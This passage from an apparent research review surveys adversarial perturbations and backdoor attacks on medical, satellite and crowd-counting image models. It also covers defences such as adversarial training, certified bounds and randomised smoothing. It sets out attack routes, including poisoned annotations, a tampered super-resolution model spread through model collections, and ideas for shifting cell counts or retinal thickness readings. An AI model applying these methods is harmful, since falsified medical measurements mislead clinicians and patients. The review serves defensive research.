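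Some of the damage may come from the blending itself. Mixing 40% of another picture into all but the finest detail is a large change, and Dräger and colleagues report no control test of an ordinary network on the altered images. They base their claim that the trigger is invisible on example pictures, which show a slight change in style. Blending the two images directly, without wavelets, produced errors on 71.3% of the UC Merced scenes instead of 73.3% but made the pictures blurrier, so the wavelets mainly help to hide the trigger.

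The land-cover attacks are intermediate. In the Zurich images, the network labeled water as railway, the next class in the list. If it shifted every label this way, a region with 30 hectares of water and 2 of railway would appear to have 30 hectares of railway. The blending also changes the average brightness of large areas, which might be revealed in calibrated satellite data by a comparison with an earlier image of the same place.

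### Backdoors in tissue, skin and eye images

*Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) identifies image classification as the most studied target of backdoor attacks, and medical work also targets classification most often. In an early radiology example, *Explainability Matters* (2021), Nwadike, Miyawaki and colleagues planted a backdoor in a chest X-ray classifier with triggers of a few pixels.

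In pathology, *BAPLe* altered only eight of 288 tiles, which was enough for its trigger to succeed more than 90% of the time on colon tissue. The trigger combines noise of up to 8 grey levels with a patch of 24 by 24 pixels in the corner, so it isn't entirely invisible. In this scenario, the attacker is an outside company that receives a few images from a hospital and returns a tuned text prompt containing the backdoor.

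*Birds look like cars* (2025) attacked a skin lesion classifier that highlights the parts of the image used in each decision. The attack succeeded about 85% of the time with any of four triggers in any corner of the image, and reduced the classifier's accuracy by up to 5 percentage points. It could also disguise the highlighted evidence, so a doctor who checked that evidence might still miss the attack.

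All of these attacks change labels. A search of one preprint server and one medical database found no backdoor study specific to microscopy or eye imaging. The crowd-counting method could in principle work in both fields. For a cell counter, the attacker would delete cells instead of heads from the annotation files. For retinal thickness, the attacker could move the annotated outer boundary by 10 µm in scans that contain the trigger. That is less than twice the depth resolution of some instruments, so a person checking the annotations could easily overlook it.

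### A super-resolution model that carries the attack

Duba-Sullivan, Young and Reid (2026), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Data-Driven Super-Resolution*, removed the need for a trigger. Earlier attacks on super-resolution altered the input picture. In this attack, the attacker alters the network's weights during training and then distributes the network, for example through a public model collection. When the network enlarges ordinary pictures, the results mislead a separate classifier.

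The training loss has two parts:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{class}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{image}}$$

The attack fine-tunes a network that enlarges images, using two training objectives. The first rewards the network when the classifier labels military aircraft as tractor trailers and everything else correctly. The second keeps the enlarged image close to the true high-resolution one. The classifier stays unchanged. The group fine-tuned three networks this way and compared them with copies fine-tuned only for image quality.

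| Network | Classes | Aircraft labeled as trailers, clean → attacked | Other classes correct under attack | PSNR, clean → attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SRCNN | 5 | 4% → 82% | 97.0% | 26.6 → 26.0 dB |
| EDSR | 5 | 4% → 68% | 97.5% | 27.5 → 26.3 dB |
| SwinIR | 5 | 4% → 80% | 98.0% | 27.3 → 27.6 dB |
| SRCNN | 20 | 0% → 24% | 84.7% | 26.1 → 23.4 dB |
| EDSR | 20 | 0% → 14% | 87.8% | 26.9 → 20.3 dB |
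| SwinIR | 20 | 0% → 26% | 85.4% | 26.1 → 20.6 dB |

With five classes, SwinIR mislabeled 40 of the 50 aircraft without any loss of PSNR. With 20 classes, the attack was much less precise and easier to see. SwinIR's typical pixel error nearly doubled, and the pictures showed artefacts and distorted colours.

Duba-Sullivan and colleagues trained each network against the same downstream classifier they tested it on, so the attacker needs a copy of that classifier. They did not check whether the attack works on other classifiers or after further training on clean data. They tried only one pair of classes.

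This too is a label attack, but according to the paper, a different first term would adapt it to other tasks. In microscopy, that term could reward an enhancement network for output in which a particular counting program finds 20% fewer cells. The images might still look sharp, and the counting program would not have been tampered with. The attacker would not need to be present when the laboratory takes its images.

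### Access and traces

The next table compares what each attacker must control and what traces an investigator might find. Some of these traces are inferred from how the attacks work, because the studies did not test whether users could detect the attacks.

| Route | Access before the measurement | Access during the measurement | Possible traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase pattern in the camera | Weights of the classifier | Modulator's computer, plus an image of the object | Commands sent to the modulator; the effect disappears when the modulator is reset |
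| Crowd-counting backdoor | 5% to 20% of training images and head lists | A way to put rain in the picture | Head lists that don't match the images; visible rain |
| Wavelet backdoor | 30% of training images and labels | A way to blend in the trigger | Wrong labels; changes in coarse brightness |
| Altered super-resolution model | The model's weights and a copy of the classifier | None | Changed weights; lower image quality; errors on ordinary aircraft |

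A forensic check of the image file would find no signs of editing after the optical attack, because the sensor recorded the picture that way. A second photograph with the modulator switched to a flat pattern could expose the attack immediately.

The backdoors require access to the training data but not to the victim's weights. Many groups download images and annotations that others have prepared, so this access may be easier to get than control of a microscope. After training, a test on clean images may show only a small loss of accuracy, and the altered annotations may no longer be available for inspection.

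Because the super-resolution attack needs no trigger, it is the easiest to use after the model has spread, but it is also easier to find. The classifier misclassified 34% to 82% of the aircraft, depending on the network and the number of classes, compared with at most 12% after clean enlargement. A user who runs the enlargement program and the classifier together on labeled aircraft would probably see the failure, but could miss it by checking only whether the enlarged pictures look good. For a measurement, the equivalent check is to compare final counts or thicknesses from enhanced images with reference values for the same specimens.

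## Why the same sensitivity appears across modalities

Optimised changes of a few grey levels have badly damaged the output of networks that analyse retinal photographs, stained tissue and street scenes, even though these images have little in common. Researchers still don't agree on the mechanism, according to *Investigating and Unmasking Feature-Level Vulnerabilities of CNNs to Adversarial Perturbations* (Coppola and Lee, 2024). More than one of the competing explanations may be right.

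### What each explanation predicts

One explanation is the large number of inputs alone, because small aligned changes add up across them, as in the thickness example. If this is the main cause, networks should be sensitive in every modality, and the gap between the effects of random and optimised noise should widen as images get larger. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Deep Diagnostic Models by Adversarial Attack* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) also cites theoretical work in which any classifier becomes vulnerable to very small changes when the data have enough dimensions.

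Another explanation is that training reinforces any pattern that correlates with the right answer, including faint textures that no doctor would recognise and that a tiny perturbation can reverse. If so, networks trained on similar data should share weaknesses even if their designs differ, and removing these patterns should reduce accuracy.

A network may also be too large for its task, and its loss can then rise steeply when the image changes slightly. Researchers call this a sharp loss surface. If this is the cause, smaller networks should resist attacks better.

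The sensitivity may also come from the measurement itself. If two different objects produce nearly the same image, any accurate method has to amplify the small difference between the images. Classical software should then be as vulnerable as neural networks, as Genzel and colleagues found for MRI reconstruction, and retraining the network shouldn't help much.

### Patterns that people do not see

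Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, looked for hidden patterns in five sets of small medical images, including tissue tiles, retinal OCT scans and chest X-rays. They used a procedure that Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues had applied to everyday photographs in 2019:

1. Train a network on ordinary images.
2. Choose a random class for each image, and change the image by at most 4 of 255 grey levels so that the network assigns it to that class.
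3. Relabel the altered image with the chosen class.
4. Train a new network on only these images, and test it on ordinary images with their correct labels.

To a person, the new training set looks mislabeled, because a tile that shows fat may be labeled "muscle". A network that learned only from the visible content would do no better than guessing. On tissue tiles, the new network reached a balanced accuracy of 59%, compared with 11% for guessing. The perturbations must therefore have contained patterns that also occur in real tissue.

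The group also used adversarial training to make networks rely less on such patterns, and tested these networks on normal images and on images degraded by noise, blur, compression and similar changes.

| Images and training | Normal images | Degraded images |
|---|---|---|
| Tissue, ordinary training | 88.6% | 24.9% |
| Tissue, adversarial training | 76.1% | 45.8% |
| OCT, ordinary training | 82.9% | 27.7% |
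| OCT, adversarial training | 72.6% | 60.9% |

The hidden patterns therefore improve accuracy under familiar conditions and reduce it when the images change. This fits the explanation well, but the images were only 32 by 32 pixels. Some patterns that look like noise at that size might be recognisable tissue structure at full resolution. The perturbations may also have contained faint traces of visible features, in which case 59% overstates what hidden patterns can do alone.

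Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, propose a reason why small changes have such a large effect on a network's features. In superposition, a network stores more features than it has dimensions. If it stores feature $j$ with strength $a_j$ along a direction $v_j$ of length 1, reading feature $k$ back gives

$$v_k \cdot \sum_j a_j v_j = a_k + \sum_{j \ne k} a_j\,(v_j \cdot v_k)$$

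The last sum is zero if all the directions are perpendicular, but a space of $d$ dimensions has room for only $d$ such directions. Suppose 100 other features each overlap with feature $k$ by 0.1. An attacker who changes each of them by 0.05, with the right sign, shifts the reading of feature $k$ by 0.5. These small changes add up inside the network just as aligned pixel changes do at the input. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) also attributes attacks to these overlaps.

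Gorton and Lewis found that superposition and robustness affected each other in toy models. In ResNet18 they tested only one direction, and found that adversarial training reduced superposition. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) argues that adversarial training makes a network drop its fragile features, so it has fewer features to store and they overlap less. When the paper tested this on synthetic data with known fragile features, the network dropped exactly those features.

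### Are medical images easier to attack?

Ma, Niu and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Medical Image Analysis Systems*, compared medical images with everyday photographs. They retrained a ResNet-50 network, pre-trained on photographs, for three yes-or-no decisions: diabetic disease in retinal photographs, melanoma in skin photographs, and a collapsed lung in chest X-rays. They then attacked each version with a budget of 1/255.

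| | Eye | Skin | Chest X-ray |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, no attack | 91.0% | 87.6% | 94.0% |
| Accuracy, single-step attack | 1.2% | 30.0% | 1.9% |
| Accuracy, projected gradient descent | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.0% |

The group rescaled its images from −1 to 1, so this budget is probably only half a grey level. The group concluded that medical images are much easier to attack than photographs, which often need a budget above 8/255.

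The figure for photographs came from another group's work on targeted attacks. Making a model assign a photograph to one chosen class out of many is harder than making it get a yes-or-no decision wrong. Ma and colleagues' own results suggest that untargeted attacks become easier with more classes. With a budget of 0.3/255, a single-step attack cut accuracy on chest X-rays to 16.3% with two classes, 10.1% with three and 3.0% with four. An untargeted attack on photographs with many classes would have been a fairer comparison. The 2021 radiology preprint used the same budget for both kinds of image and found the photographs more resistant, but the photographs were small, which may have left the attacker fewer pixels to change.

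Ma and colleagues attribute the sensitivity mainly to oversized networks. They plotted the loss around individual images and found it much steeper for medical images than for photographs. But they used only one size of network, so they couldn't show that size was the cause. *On the role of deep learning model complexity in adversarial robustness* (2022) varied complexity and found that simpler medical networks were more robust. It recommends choosing the simplest of equally accurate networks.

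Smaller super-resolution networks tended to resist attacks better than larger ones, but in pathology, Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues found a larger convolutional network about as vulnerable as a smaller one. Network size seems to affect vulnerability in some settings but not to explain the sensitivity in general.

Attacks on medical images were also easier to detect than attacks on photographs. Ma and colleagues trained detectors on the features the network computes just before its decision. Their best detector separated attacked from clean images with an area under the curve above 0.99 for every attack and dataset, while similar detectors often score below 0.80 against some attacks on photographs. The researchers suggest that attacks on medical images disturb areas far from the lesion, which produces unusual features.

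Another possible reason is that the attacks went further than necessary. On chest X-rays, projected gradient descent pushed accuracy below 1% with a budget of just 0.3/255. If the group used 1/255 in its detection tests, the attack would have kept moving the image deep into the wrong class, where its features would stand out. Attacked photographs can also be detected. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Learning Models Are Vulnerable, but Adversarial Examples Are Even More Vulnerable*, slid a mask across small photographs and found that the network's confidence varied more on attacked photographs than on clean ones.

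### What makes an attack transfer

In *Adversarial Attack Vulnerability of Medical Image Analysis Systems*, Bortsova, González-Gonzalo and colleagues (2020) studied black-box attacks on retinal photographs, chest X-rays and tissue patches. They computed each perturbation on a substitute network and tested it on a separate target network. They limited the change to each pixel to 0.02 on a scale from −1 to 1, or about 2.5 grey levels.

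The experiments varied three things that the two networks might share: pre-training on everyday photographs, the medical training images, and the architecture (Inception-v3 or DenseNet-121). The table gives the target network's area under the curve, so a lower value means a more damaging attack.

| Substitute and target | Eye | Chest X-ray | Pathology |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack, pre-trained | 0.94 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
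| No attack, random starting weights | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Both pre-trained, same architecture | 0.00 | 0.31 | 0.61 |
| Both pre-trained, different architectures | 0.24 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Both random, same architecture | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.41 |
| Both random, different architectures | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| Both random, same architecture, different training images | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| Both random, different architectures and training images | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.74 |

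For eye and chest images, shared pre-training made networks much more vulnerable to each other's perturbations, even when their architectures differed. For pathology images, it made them less vulnerable. Bortsova and colleagues point out that pre-training improved accuracy most for eye images and not at all for pathology, and suggest that networks keep more of what they learned from photographs when it is useful. This explanation is plausible, but it rests on three datasets and doesn't fit their test with a tenth of the training images, where pre-training made pathology networks slightly more vulnerable to each other's perturbations without improving their accuracy.

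Attacks were also weaker when the networks were trained on different images, even though those images came from a random split of one dataset. With the same architecture, about 70% of the damage remained for eye images and chest X-rays, but only about 43% for pathology. Some of the vulnerability therefore comes from patterns common to the whole dataset, as the hidden-pattern explanation predicts. The rest seems to depend on the particular images each network was trained on.

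As in the test on cell nuclei, poor transfer doesn't prove that a network is robust. When Bortsova and colleagues trained networks for eye images from random weights on a tenth of the data, the attack lowered the area under the curve only from 0.61 to 0.60, but these networks were only slightly better than chance before the attack.

### What universal patterns have in common

Hirano, Minagi and Takemoto (2021), in *Universal adversarial attacks on deep neural networks for medical image classification*, computed universal patterns for seven architectures and three kinds of image. They set the Euclidean norm of each pattern as a percentage of an average image's norm. The typical changes in the table are estimates based on those norms.

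| Images | Size limit | Typical change | Labels changed, universal pattern | Labels changed, random pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin | 4% | about 7 grey levels | 88–95% | 5–17% |
| Retinal OCT | 6% | about 3 grey levels | 50–73% | 0.2–1.4% |
| Chest X-ray | 4% | about 5 grey levels | 49–82% | 2–7% |

The lower rates for OCT don't necessarily mean these networks are more robust. The test scans are split equally among four classes, so a pattern that makes the network give every scan the same label changes about 75% of the labels. Most of the networks came close to that limit.

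The group made a new pattern for each network, so the table doesn't show that one pattern works on all seven. On OCT, the pattern for Inception-v3 pushed most scans into the class for abnormal blood vessels, while the one for ResNet50 pushed them into the class for diabetic swelling. The patterns for VGG16 and VGG19, which have similar designs, pushed most X-rays into opposite classes. Each network has directions that move many images towards the same class, but the directions and classes vary between networks. The universal pattern for pathology encoders is better evidence of shared structure because it transferred between encoders.

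Minagi, Hirano and Takemoto (2022), in *Natural Images Allow Universal Adversarial Attacks on Medical Image Classification*, computed adversarial patterns from 100,000 everyday photographs, using the weights of the medical networks but no medical images. On Inception-v3, these patterns changed about 80% of the labels for skin images and 40% to 60% for OCT scans. They had less effect, but still some, on networks trained from random weights. Shared pre-training therefore contributes to the vulnerability, but networks never trained on everyday photographs can also be vulnerable.

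Coppola and Lee traced some of the sensitivity to a network's first layer, where each channel is the output of one small filter. They ran a clean and an attacked version of the same picture through the network, then replaced selected first-layer channels from the clean version with those from the attacked one. In a network for small photographs, replacing three of the 16 channels could lower accuracy by as much as 98%, though most sets of three did little harm. Channels with larger filter weights tended to be more vulnerable, and largely the same channels mattered under three different attacks. If medical networks keep such filters from pre-training, this could help explain why attacks transfer between them, but Coppola and Lee did not test medical images.

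### Why random noise is a poor guide

In the transfer study, Bortsova and colleagues shuffled the pixels of each perturbation as a control, which kept the size of every change but destroyed the arrangement. At the budget in the table, the single-step attack on networks with random starting weights lowered the area under the curve from 0.86 to 0.44 on eye images, while the shuffled version lowered it only to 0.85. On pathology images, the attack lowered it from 0.87 to 0.56, and the shuffled version had no effect.

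Even a large number of random trials wouldn't produce a shift as large as the one from the worst pattern. In the thickness example, if random shifts follow a bell curve, a shift of just 1 µm is ten standard deviations out. A laboratory could test a billion noisy copies of a scan without seeing a shift that size, and the worst pattern causes a far larger one.

Noise tests are still useful. *Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification* (2026) distinguishes the probability that an ordinary disturbance causes an error from the existence of a single harmful perturbation, and argues that the probability is more relevant to everyday use. A clinic can use this average-case measure to assess the risk from a noisy camera, but it needs the worst case to assess the risk from fraud.

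### Can these studies be compared?

The studies may differ too much to support a general conclusion. A perturbation limit of 0.02 allows a change of 5 grey levels when pixel values run from 0 to 1, but half that when they run from −1 to 1. In Hirano and colleagues' study, the 6% limit for OCT allowed a smaller typical change than the 4% limit for skin, because OCT scans are mostly dark. The same change can also be easier to see in one modality than in another. Bortsova and colleagues found perturbations most noticeable in X-rays, and argue that this undermines the claim that medical images are easy to attack. In their black-box tests, the perturbations became visible before they reached their full effect.

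Using the same attack settings across modalities doesn't isolate the effect of modality. *Adversarial Robustness Analysis of Vision-Language Models in Medical Image Segmentation* (2025) reports that an intermediate attack damaged masks more on greyscale heart scans than on colour images, and suggests that when an attack affects only one colour channel, the others can compensate. But a gradient attack can change all three channels, which gives it more values to alter, so differences between the tasks or models could explain the result just as well.

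*Beyond Attack Success Rate* (Curl, Ampomah and colleagues, 2026) tested seven attacks and seven networks on pathology, skin, eye and chest images. For transformers, it found almost no correlation (0.01) between the success rate and the Euclidean size of the perturbation. However, the networks were never trained on the medical tasks. Such networks would probably give mostly wrong labels even without an attack, and the study counts every wrong label after a perturbation as a success. The low correlation is therefore weak evidence of how perturbation size affects a working diagnostic model.

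The objection rules out ranking modalities by vulnerability, including the claim that medical images are easier to attack than photographs. It applies much less to comparisons within one study, where the images, scale and network stay the same. In eye, skin, chest and tissue images, an optimised perturbation did far more harm than a random one of similar size. Attacks also generally weakened when the substitute network differed more from the target network in architecture or training data. Adversarial training made networks much more robust in all five of Mouton and colleagues' datasets, but somewhat reduced accuracy on unaltered images.

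These findings fit the explanations based on many inputs and hidden patterns better than the one based on oversized networks. But all the medical results except the damaged masks concern labels rather than measurements.

### Weak models and ambiguous data

Some sensitivity is unavoidable in a model that measures anything. Suppose two eyes differ in retinal thickness by $\Delta$, and their images differ by a Euclidean distance $D$. A model that measures both correctly has to change its reading by $\Delta$ over that distance, so somewhere between the two images

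$$\text{gain} \ge \frac{\Delta}{D}$$

This minimum comes from the data, and only the gain above it is a weakness of the model.

In an image of 256 by 256 pixels where each row covers 5 µm of depth, thickening the retina by 10 µm moves its boundary by two rows and changes 512 pixels. If each of those pixels changes by half the intensity scale, $D$ is about 11.3, and the minimum gain is about 0.9 µm per unit. Changing every pixel by one grey level gives a Euclidean distance of about 1, so even a very good model could be wrong by about 0.9 µm. The linear model in the thickness example was wrong by 25.7 µm, and nearly all of that error comes from the model's own weakness.

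At the other extreme, in remote pulse measurement, an attack of one grey level can add a false pulse as strong as the real one. No method that relies on skin colour alone could reliably tell the two apart, however well it is trained. A second kind of measurement, such as a sensor on the finger, can resolve the ambiguity.

For labels, a human reader can roughly check whether an attack has removed the information the network needed. The pathologist in Foote and colleagues' study still recognised the tumours after the attack, so the images contained information that the network had missed. Attack patterns computed on everyday photographs also point to a weakness of the models, because nothing in a photograph of a dog or a car should make two retinal diseases harder to tell apart.

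## Defences, detection and their cost

A defence may reduce a measurement's excess sensitivity, but none can remove the sensitivity that the measurement needs to work. The most common defence is adversarial training, which also helped on tissue slides and hyperspectral images.

### Training against the worst perturbation

Ordinary training adjusts a network's weights $\theta$ to make its average loss small. Adversarial training makes the loss small at the worst point within the budget:

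$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} \ell\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big]$$

The training program approximates the inner maximum by attacking the model. For each batch of images, it computes perturbations, usually with projected gradient descent, then updates the weights using the altered images and the correct answers. Each attack step takes about as much computation as an ordinary training step, so ten attack steps make training roughly eleven times slower.

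For a measurement, this objective can pull readings towards the mean. In the linear thickness model, suppose every eye is 20 µm above or below the mean. If training multiplies the model's response by a factor $k$ between 0 and 1, a clean reading is off by $20(1-k)$ µm, and an attack of one grey level adds $25.7k$ µm. The worst error, $20 + 5.7k$ µm, is smallest at $k = 0$, where the model's output does not depend on the scan and every patient gets the mean thickness. With a budget of half a grey level, the worst error is $20 - 7.15k$ µm, which is smallest at $k = 1$, where training leaves the model unchanged.

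A real network can do better by learning to rely on the pixels near the retinal boundaries, where a true change in thickness shows most strongly. But a laboratory should still check whether an adversarially trained model underestimates thick retinas and overestimates thin ones.

In *Towards Robust General Medical Image Segmentation*, Daza, Pérez and Arbeláez (2021) tested "free" adversarial training, which needs less computation because it uses each gradient calculation to update both the perturbation and the weights. They trained a network called ROG on ten tasks of outlining organs and tumours in CT and MRI scans, with a perturbation budget of 8/255. The training generally made the masks more robust, especially for large structures such as the liver, and in most tasks it did not greatly reduce accuracy on clean scans.

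ROG's average Dice score on the official clean test was 0.69, compared with 0.75 for nnU-Net, a leading method. nnU-Net has a different design and combines several models, so this gap doesn't measure how much adversarial training lowered ROG's score. The attacks targeted the segmentation, an intermediate step, so their effect on a measured organ volume is unknown.

### Penalising an unstable output

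Nguyen and Raff proposed a defence specifically for regression. In its simplest form, it adds a second term to the squared error:

$$\big(y - f(x)\big)^2 + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_\delta\Big[\big(f(x+\delta) - f(x)\big)^2\Big]$$

The new term is the average squared response to random perturbations. Random noise is a poor test of robustness but is more useful as a training penalty. For a linear model with independent, uniformly distributed noise of up to ε per input, the term equals $\lambda\epsilon^2\|g\|_2^2/3$, where $g$ is the model's gradient with respect to its inputs. Training therefore shrinks the gradient, which also limits the worst-case response.

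The full method ignores small changes in the output to leave room for real differences. For each training example, it finds the nearest other example and penalises a change in the output only if the change exceeds the difference between their true values.

One of the test datasets describes each CT slice with 384 numbers, from which the network estimates the slice's position along the body. The table gives root-mean-square errors, calculated from the published mean squared errors, in the dataset's own position units.

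| Defence | No attack | Projected gradient descent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.7 | 22.8 |
| Penalty on the gradient | 10.1 | 19.4 |
| Stability penalty | 12.0 | 17.9 |
| Both penalties and a loss less sensitive to outliers | 11.4 | 16.4 |

The stability penalty lowered the error under attack by about a fifth but raised the error on unaltered images by about a quarter. A user who rarely faces attacks would therefore get worse measurements on average.

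The largest improvement was on a dataset of crime statistics, where the penalty reduced the mean squared error under attack by a factor of 7. But it also reduced the error without an attack by a factor of 7.3, so the undefended network was probably badly fitted. The networks had only one hidden layer and took tables of numbers as input, so the method may behave differently on images.

### A guaranteed interval for a count

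Unlike these two methods, a certified bound rules out a stronger attack, because it holds for every perturbation within the budget.

One way to compute such a bound is to pass intervals through the network instead of single values. If a layer computes $Wx + b$ and its inputs lie within $r$ of their central values $c$, its outputs lie within $|W|r$ of $Wc + b$, where $|W|$ contains the absolute values of the weights. For a density map, the last layer gives a lower and an upper value at every position, and summing the lower values and the upper values separately gives an interval for the count.

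These intervals can be much too wide because the method treats related values as independent. For example, if one unit computes $x$, another computes $-x$, and the next layer adds them, the result is always zero, but interval propagation gives a range from $-2\epsilon$ to $2\epsilon$.

In *Bound Tightening Network for Robust Crowd Counting*, Wu (2024) therefore trained MCNN, a small crowd-counting network, to produce narrow intervals as well as accurate counts. The table gives the average distance, in people, between the true count and the farther end of the interval. The first row gives the ordinary error.

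| Budget | Dense crowds, ordinary training | Dense crowds, trained for bounds | Street scenes, ordinary training | Street scenes, trained for bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 110.2 | 120.6 | 25.2 | 35.4 |
| 1/255 | 2,967.5 | 157.2 | 667.3 | 39.3 |
| 3/255 | 20,883.3 | 235.5 | 5,048.0 | 46.9 |
| 5/255 | 49,628.5 | 326.6 | 11,537.6 | 54.6 |

The huge values for ordinary training reflect loose bounds and don't mean that an attack could add 49,000 people to a picture.

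Wu does not report the width of the intervals, but the errors limit it. An interval can't be wider than twice the worst-case error or narrower than the worst-case error minus the ordinary error. For street scenes, which contain about 124 people on average, the average width is therefore between 4 and 79 people at one grey level and between 19 and 109 at five levels. For the dense crowds at five levels, it is between 206 and 653 people, which would make the guarantee of little use for many pictures.

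On street scenes, when pixels can change by one grey level, the worst-case error is 39 people, but 35 of those are error the network already makes on clean images. Training for certified bounds raised that clean-image error by about 40%, from 25 people to 35. The choice of network also reduces accuracy. On clean images of dense crowds, the certified MCNN was off by 121 people, while SASNet, one of the undefended networks in Liu and colleagues' patch tests, was off by 53.

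### Certifying a network by adding noise

Randomised smoothing is better suited to large networks. It replaces the model's output with its average over many noisy copies of the image, $g(x) = \mathbb{E}[f(x+e)]$, where $e$ is noise with standard deviation σ in each pixel. *Evaluating randomized smoothing as a defense against adversarial attacks in trajectory prediction* (2026) notes that the method doesn't require retraining the original model.

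Zhang and Frank (2026), in *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression*, derive a guarantee for continuous outputs. If the model's readings on the noisy copies have variance $C$, the averaged reading stays within a tolerance τ for every perturbation with a Euclidean size below

$$R = \sigma\sqrt{\ln\!\left(1 + \frac{\tau^2}{C}\right)}$$

For the linear thickness model, noise with σ = 0.25 gives a standard deviation of 6.4 µm. With a tolerance of 8 µm, about the repeatability limit of the OCT machine, $R$ is 0.24, which covers a change of about a quarter of a grey level in every pixel. Zhang and Frank also derive a tighter bound that uses the gradient of the averaged output. This raises $R$ to 0.31, the exact limit for this model.

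Averaging doesn't change the linear model's readings, because positive and negative noise cancel. Smoothing therefore certifies the model's sensitivity without reducing it, but it can reduce the sensitivity of a network whose output changes sharply and irregularly between nearby images.

Randomized smoothing is slow because each reading requires many runs of the model. *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) calls this the method's main weakness. The certificate also guarantees only that a reading is stable, so a certified reading can still be wrong. *Position* (2025) argues that certified robustness does not yet imply model security. The smoothing guarantees it describes apply to additive perturbations, so they wouldn't automatically cover a scratched lens, for example.

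### Checking one output against another

A system can detect an attack instead of resisting it. *Using Depth for Pixel-Wise Detection of Adversarial Attacks in Crowd Counting* trains one network to estimate both crowd density and depth. The two outputs share features, so an attack on the density estimate is likely to disturb the depth estimate too. The system compares the estimated depth with a reference, such as a sensor reading, and flags pixels where they differ too much.

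In the main experiment, the attacker could change a quarter of each picture by up to 15 grey levels. The pictures contained about 66 people on average, and the counting error without an attack was 4.3. The table shows results for one 19-step attack. An attacker who knows about the check also tries to keep the depth unchanged, and a weight sets how much this second goal matters. The detection score is the overlap (IoU) between the flagged and altered areas.

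| Attacker | Detection | Counting error |
|---|---|---|
| Unaware of the check | 0.58 | 64.6 people |
| Aware, weight 0.01 | 0.45 | 63.8 people |
| Aware, weight 1 | 0.36 | 36.7 people |
| Aware, weight 100 | 0.30 | 14.8 people |

Flagging a random quarter of the pixels would give an overlap of 0.14. The paper concludes that an attacker can't do serious damage without being detected. The check forces a trade-off, but an error of 15 people is more than three times the clean error and over a fifth of the average crowd. A user would also need to know how often the system raises an alarm for attacked pictures and for clean ones, which the overlap doesn't measure.

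The attacks in the table maximise errors in the density map, not in the count. On another dataset, a single step caused a count error of 79 people, while 19 steps with the same budget caused an error of only 49. An attack that targeted the count directly and kept every depth value just below the alarm threshold might do more damage.

*Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Monteuuis and Petit, 2026) compares the boxes from an object detector with the masks from a segmentation network. All 30 pairs of models separated clean from attacked street scenes with an area under the curve above 0.85, and the best reached 0.999. Detection worked even when an attack on one model also damaged the other, because the two made different mistakes.

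However, each of these attacks targeted only one model. In Wong and colleagues' depth experiments, a single perturbation computed on two networks fooled each of them as well as separate perturbations did. Mao, Gupta and colleagues (2020) found in *Multitask Learning Strengthens Adversarial Robustness* that attacks become harder as they target more tasks. A second output may therefore make an attack harder without preventing it.

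Detectors can also be trained to recognise attacked images. Joel, Avesta and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Detection Schemes for Adversarial Images against Deep Learning Models*, trained such detectors on radiology images. At a perturbation budget of 0.004, their best detector was 100% accurate for CT and mammography and 90% for MRI, but detection was weaker for very small perturbations. The attacks changed the classifier's labels and were not designed to evade the detector.

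### Shifting the image and averaging

*Test-Time Defense Against Adversarial Attacks via Stochastic Resonance of Latent Ensembles* describes a defence that needs no training. It shifts the image by up to three pixels in each direction, which gives 49 copies including the original, then computes the features of each copy, realigns them and averages them. Averaging should preserve real structure and partly cancel the effects of a perturbation.

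If the effects on the 49 copies were uncorrelated, averaging would reduce the disturbance to about a seventh. But the paper measured correlations of 0.31 to 0.41 in most layers of a transformer under an attack that took the defence into account. With a correlation of 0.35, averaging would leave about 60% of the disturbance if all the effects were equally large.

On an adversarially trained classifier for small photographs, the method raised accuracy under a 100-step attack from 46.4% to 55.2%. When the attacker computed gradients through all the shifted copies, accuracy was 52.4%, so about two thirds of the gain remained.

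For map outputs, the paper reports only attacks designed without accounting for the defence. At a budget of 0.005, the new method reduced the average stereo disparity error from 64.0 to 18.0 pixels, but simple randomised smoothing reduced it to 11.1. The new method did better than smoothing at larger budgets. For optical flow, it removed up to 29% of the error the attack added.

The depth results depend heavily on the error measure. With the smaller of two encoders, the defence removed 68% of the added error by a squared relative score. But the root-mean-square error was 0.40 m without an attack, 0.65 m under attack and 0.56 m with the defence, so in metres it removed only about a third. With the larger encoder, it removed 7%.

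According to the paper, attacks on the full defence are impractical because the memory needed for one image grows from 0.35 to 10.6 gigabytes. This is weak protection, since many graphics cards have more memory than that and an attacker could process the copies one at a time.

### Why weak attacks make defences look strong

An attack may fail because its search was poor, even if the model is still vulnerable. For example, a defence such as rounding pixel values can leave the search without a usable gradient.

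Something similar can happen by accident during adversarial training. *On Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models* (2023) compared training on half clean and half attacked images with training on only attacked images. The network trained on the mixture resisted projected gradient descent better but was much weaker against other attacks, probably because training had made its gradients misleading. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation* (2024) found that two published methods using this mixture produced networks with no robustness.

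Croce, Singh and Hein (2023), in *Towards Reliable Evaluation and Fast Training of Robust Semantic Segmentation Models*, also report that earlier attacks severely overestimated robustness. In tests by Daza and colleagues, the summary score for an undefended network, averaged over perturbation sizes, fell from 0.48 under ordinary projected gradient descent to 0.30 under a version that adjusts its own step size.

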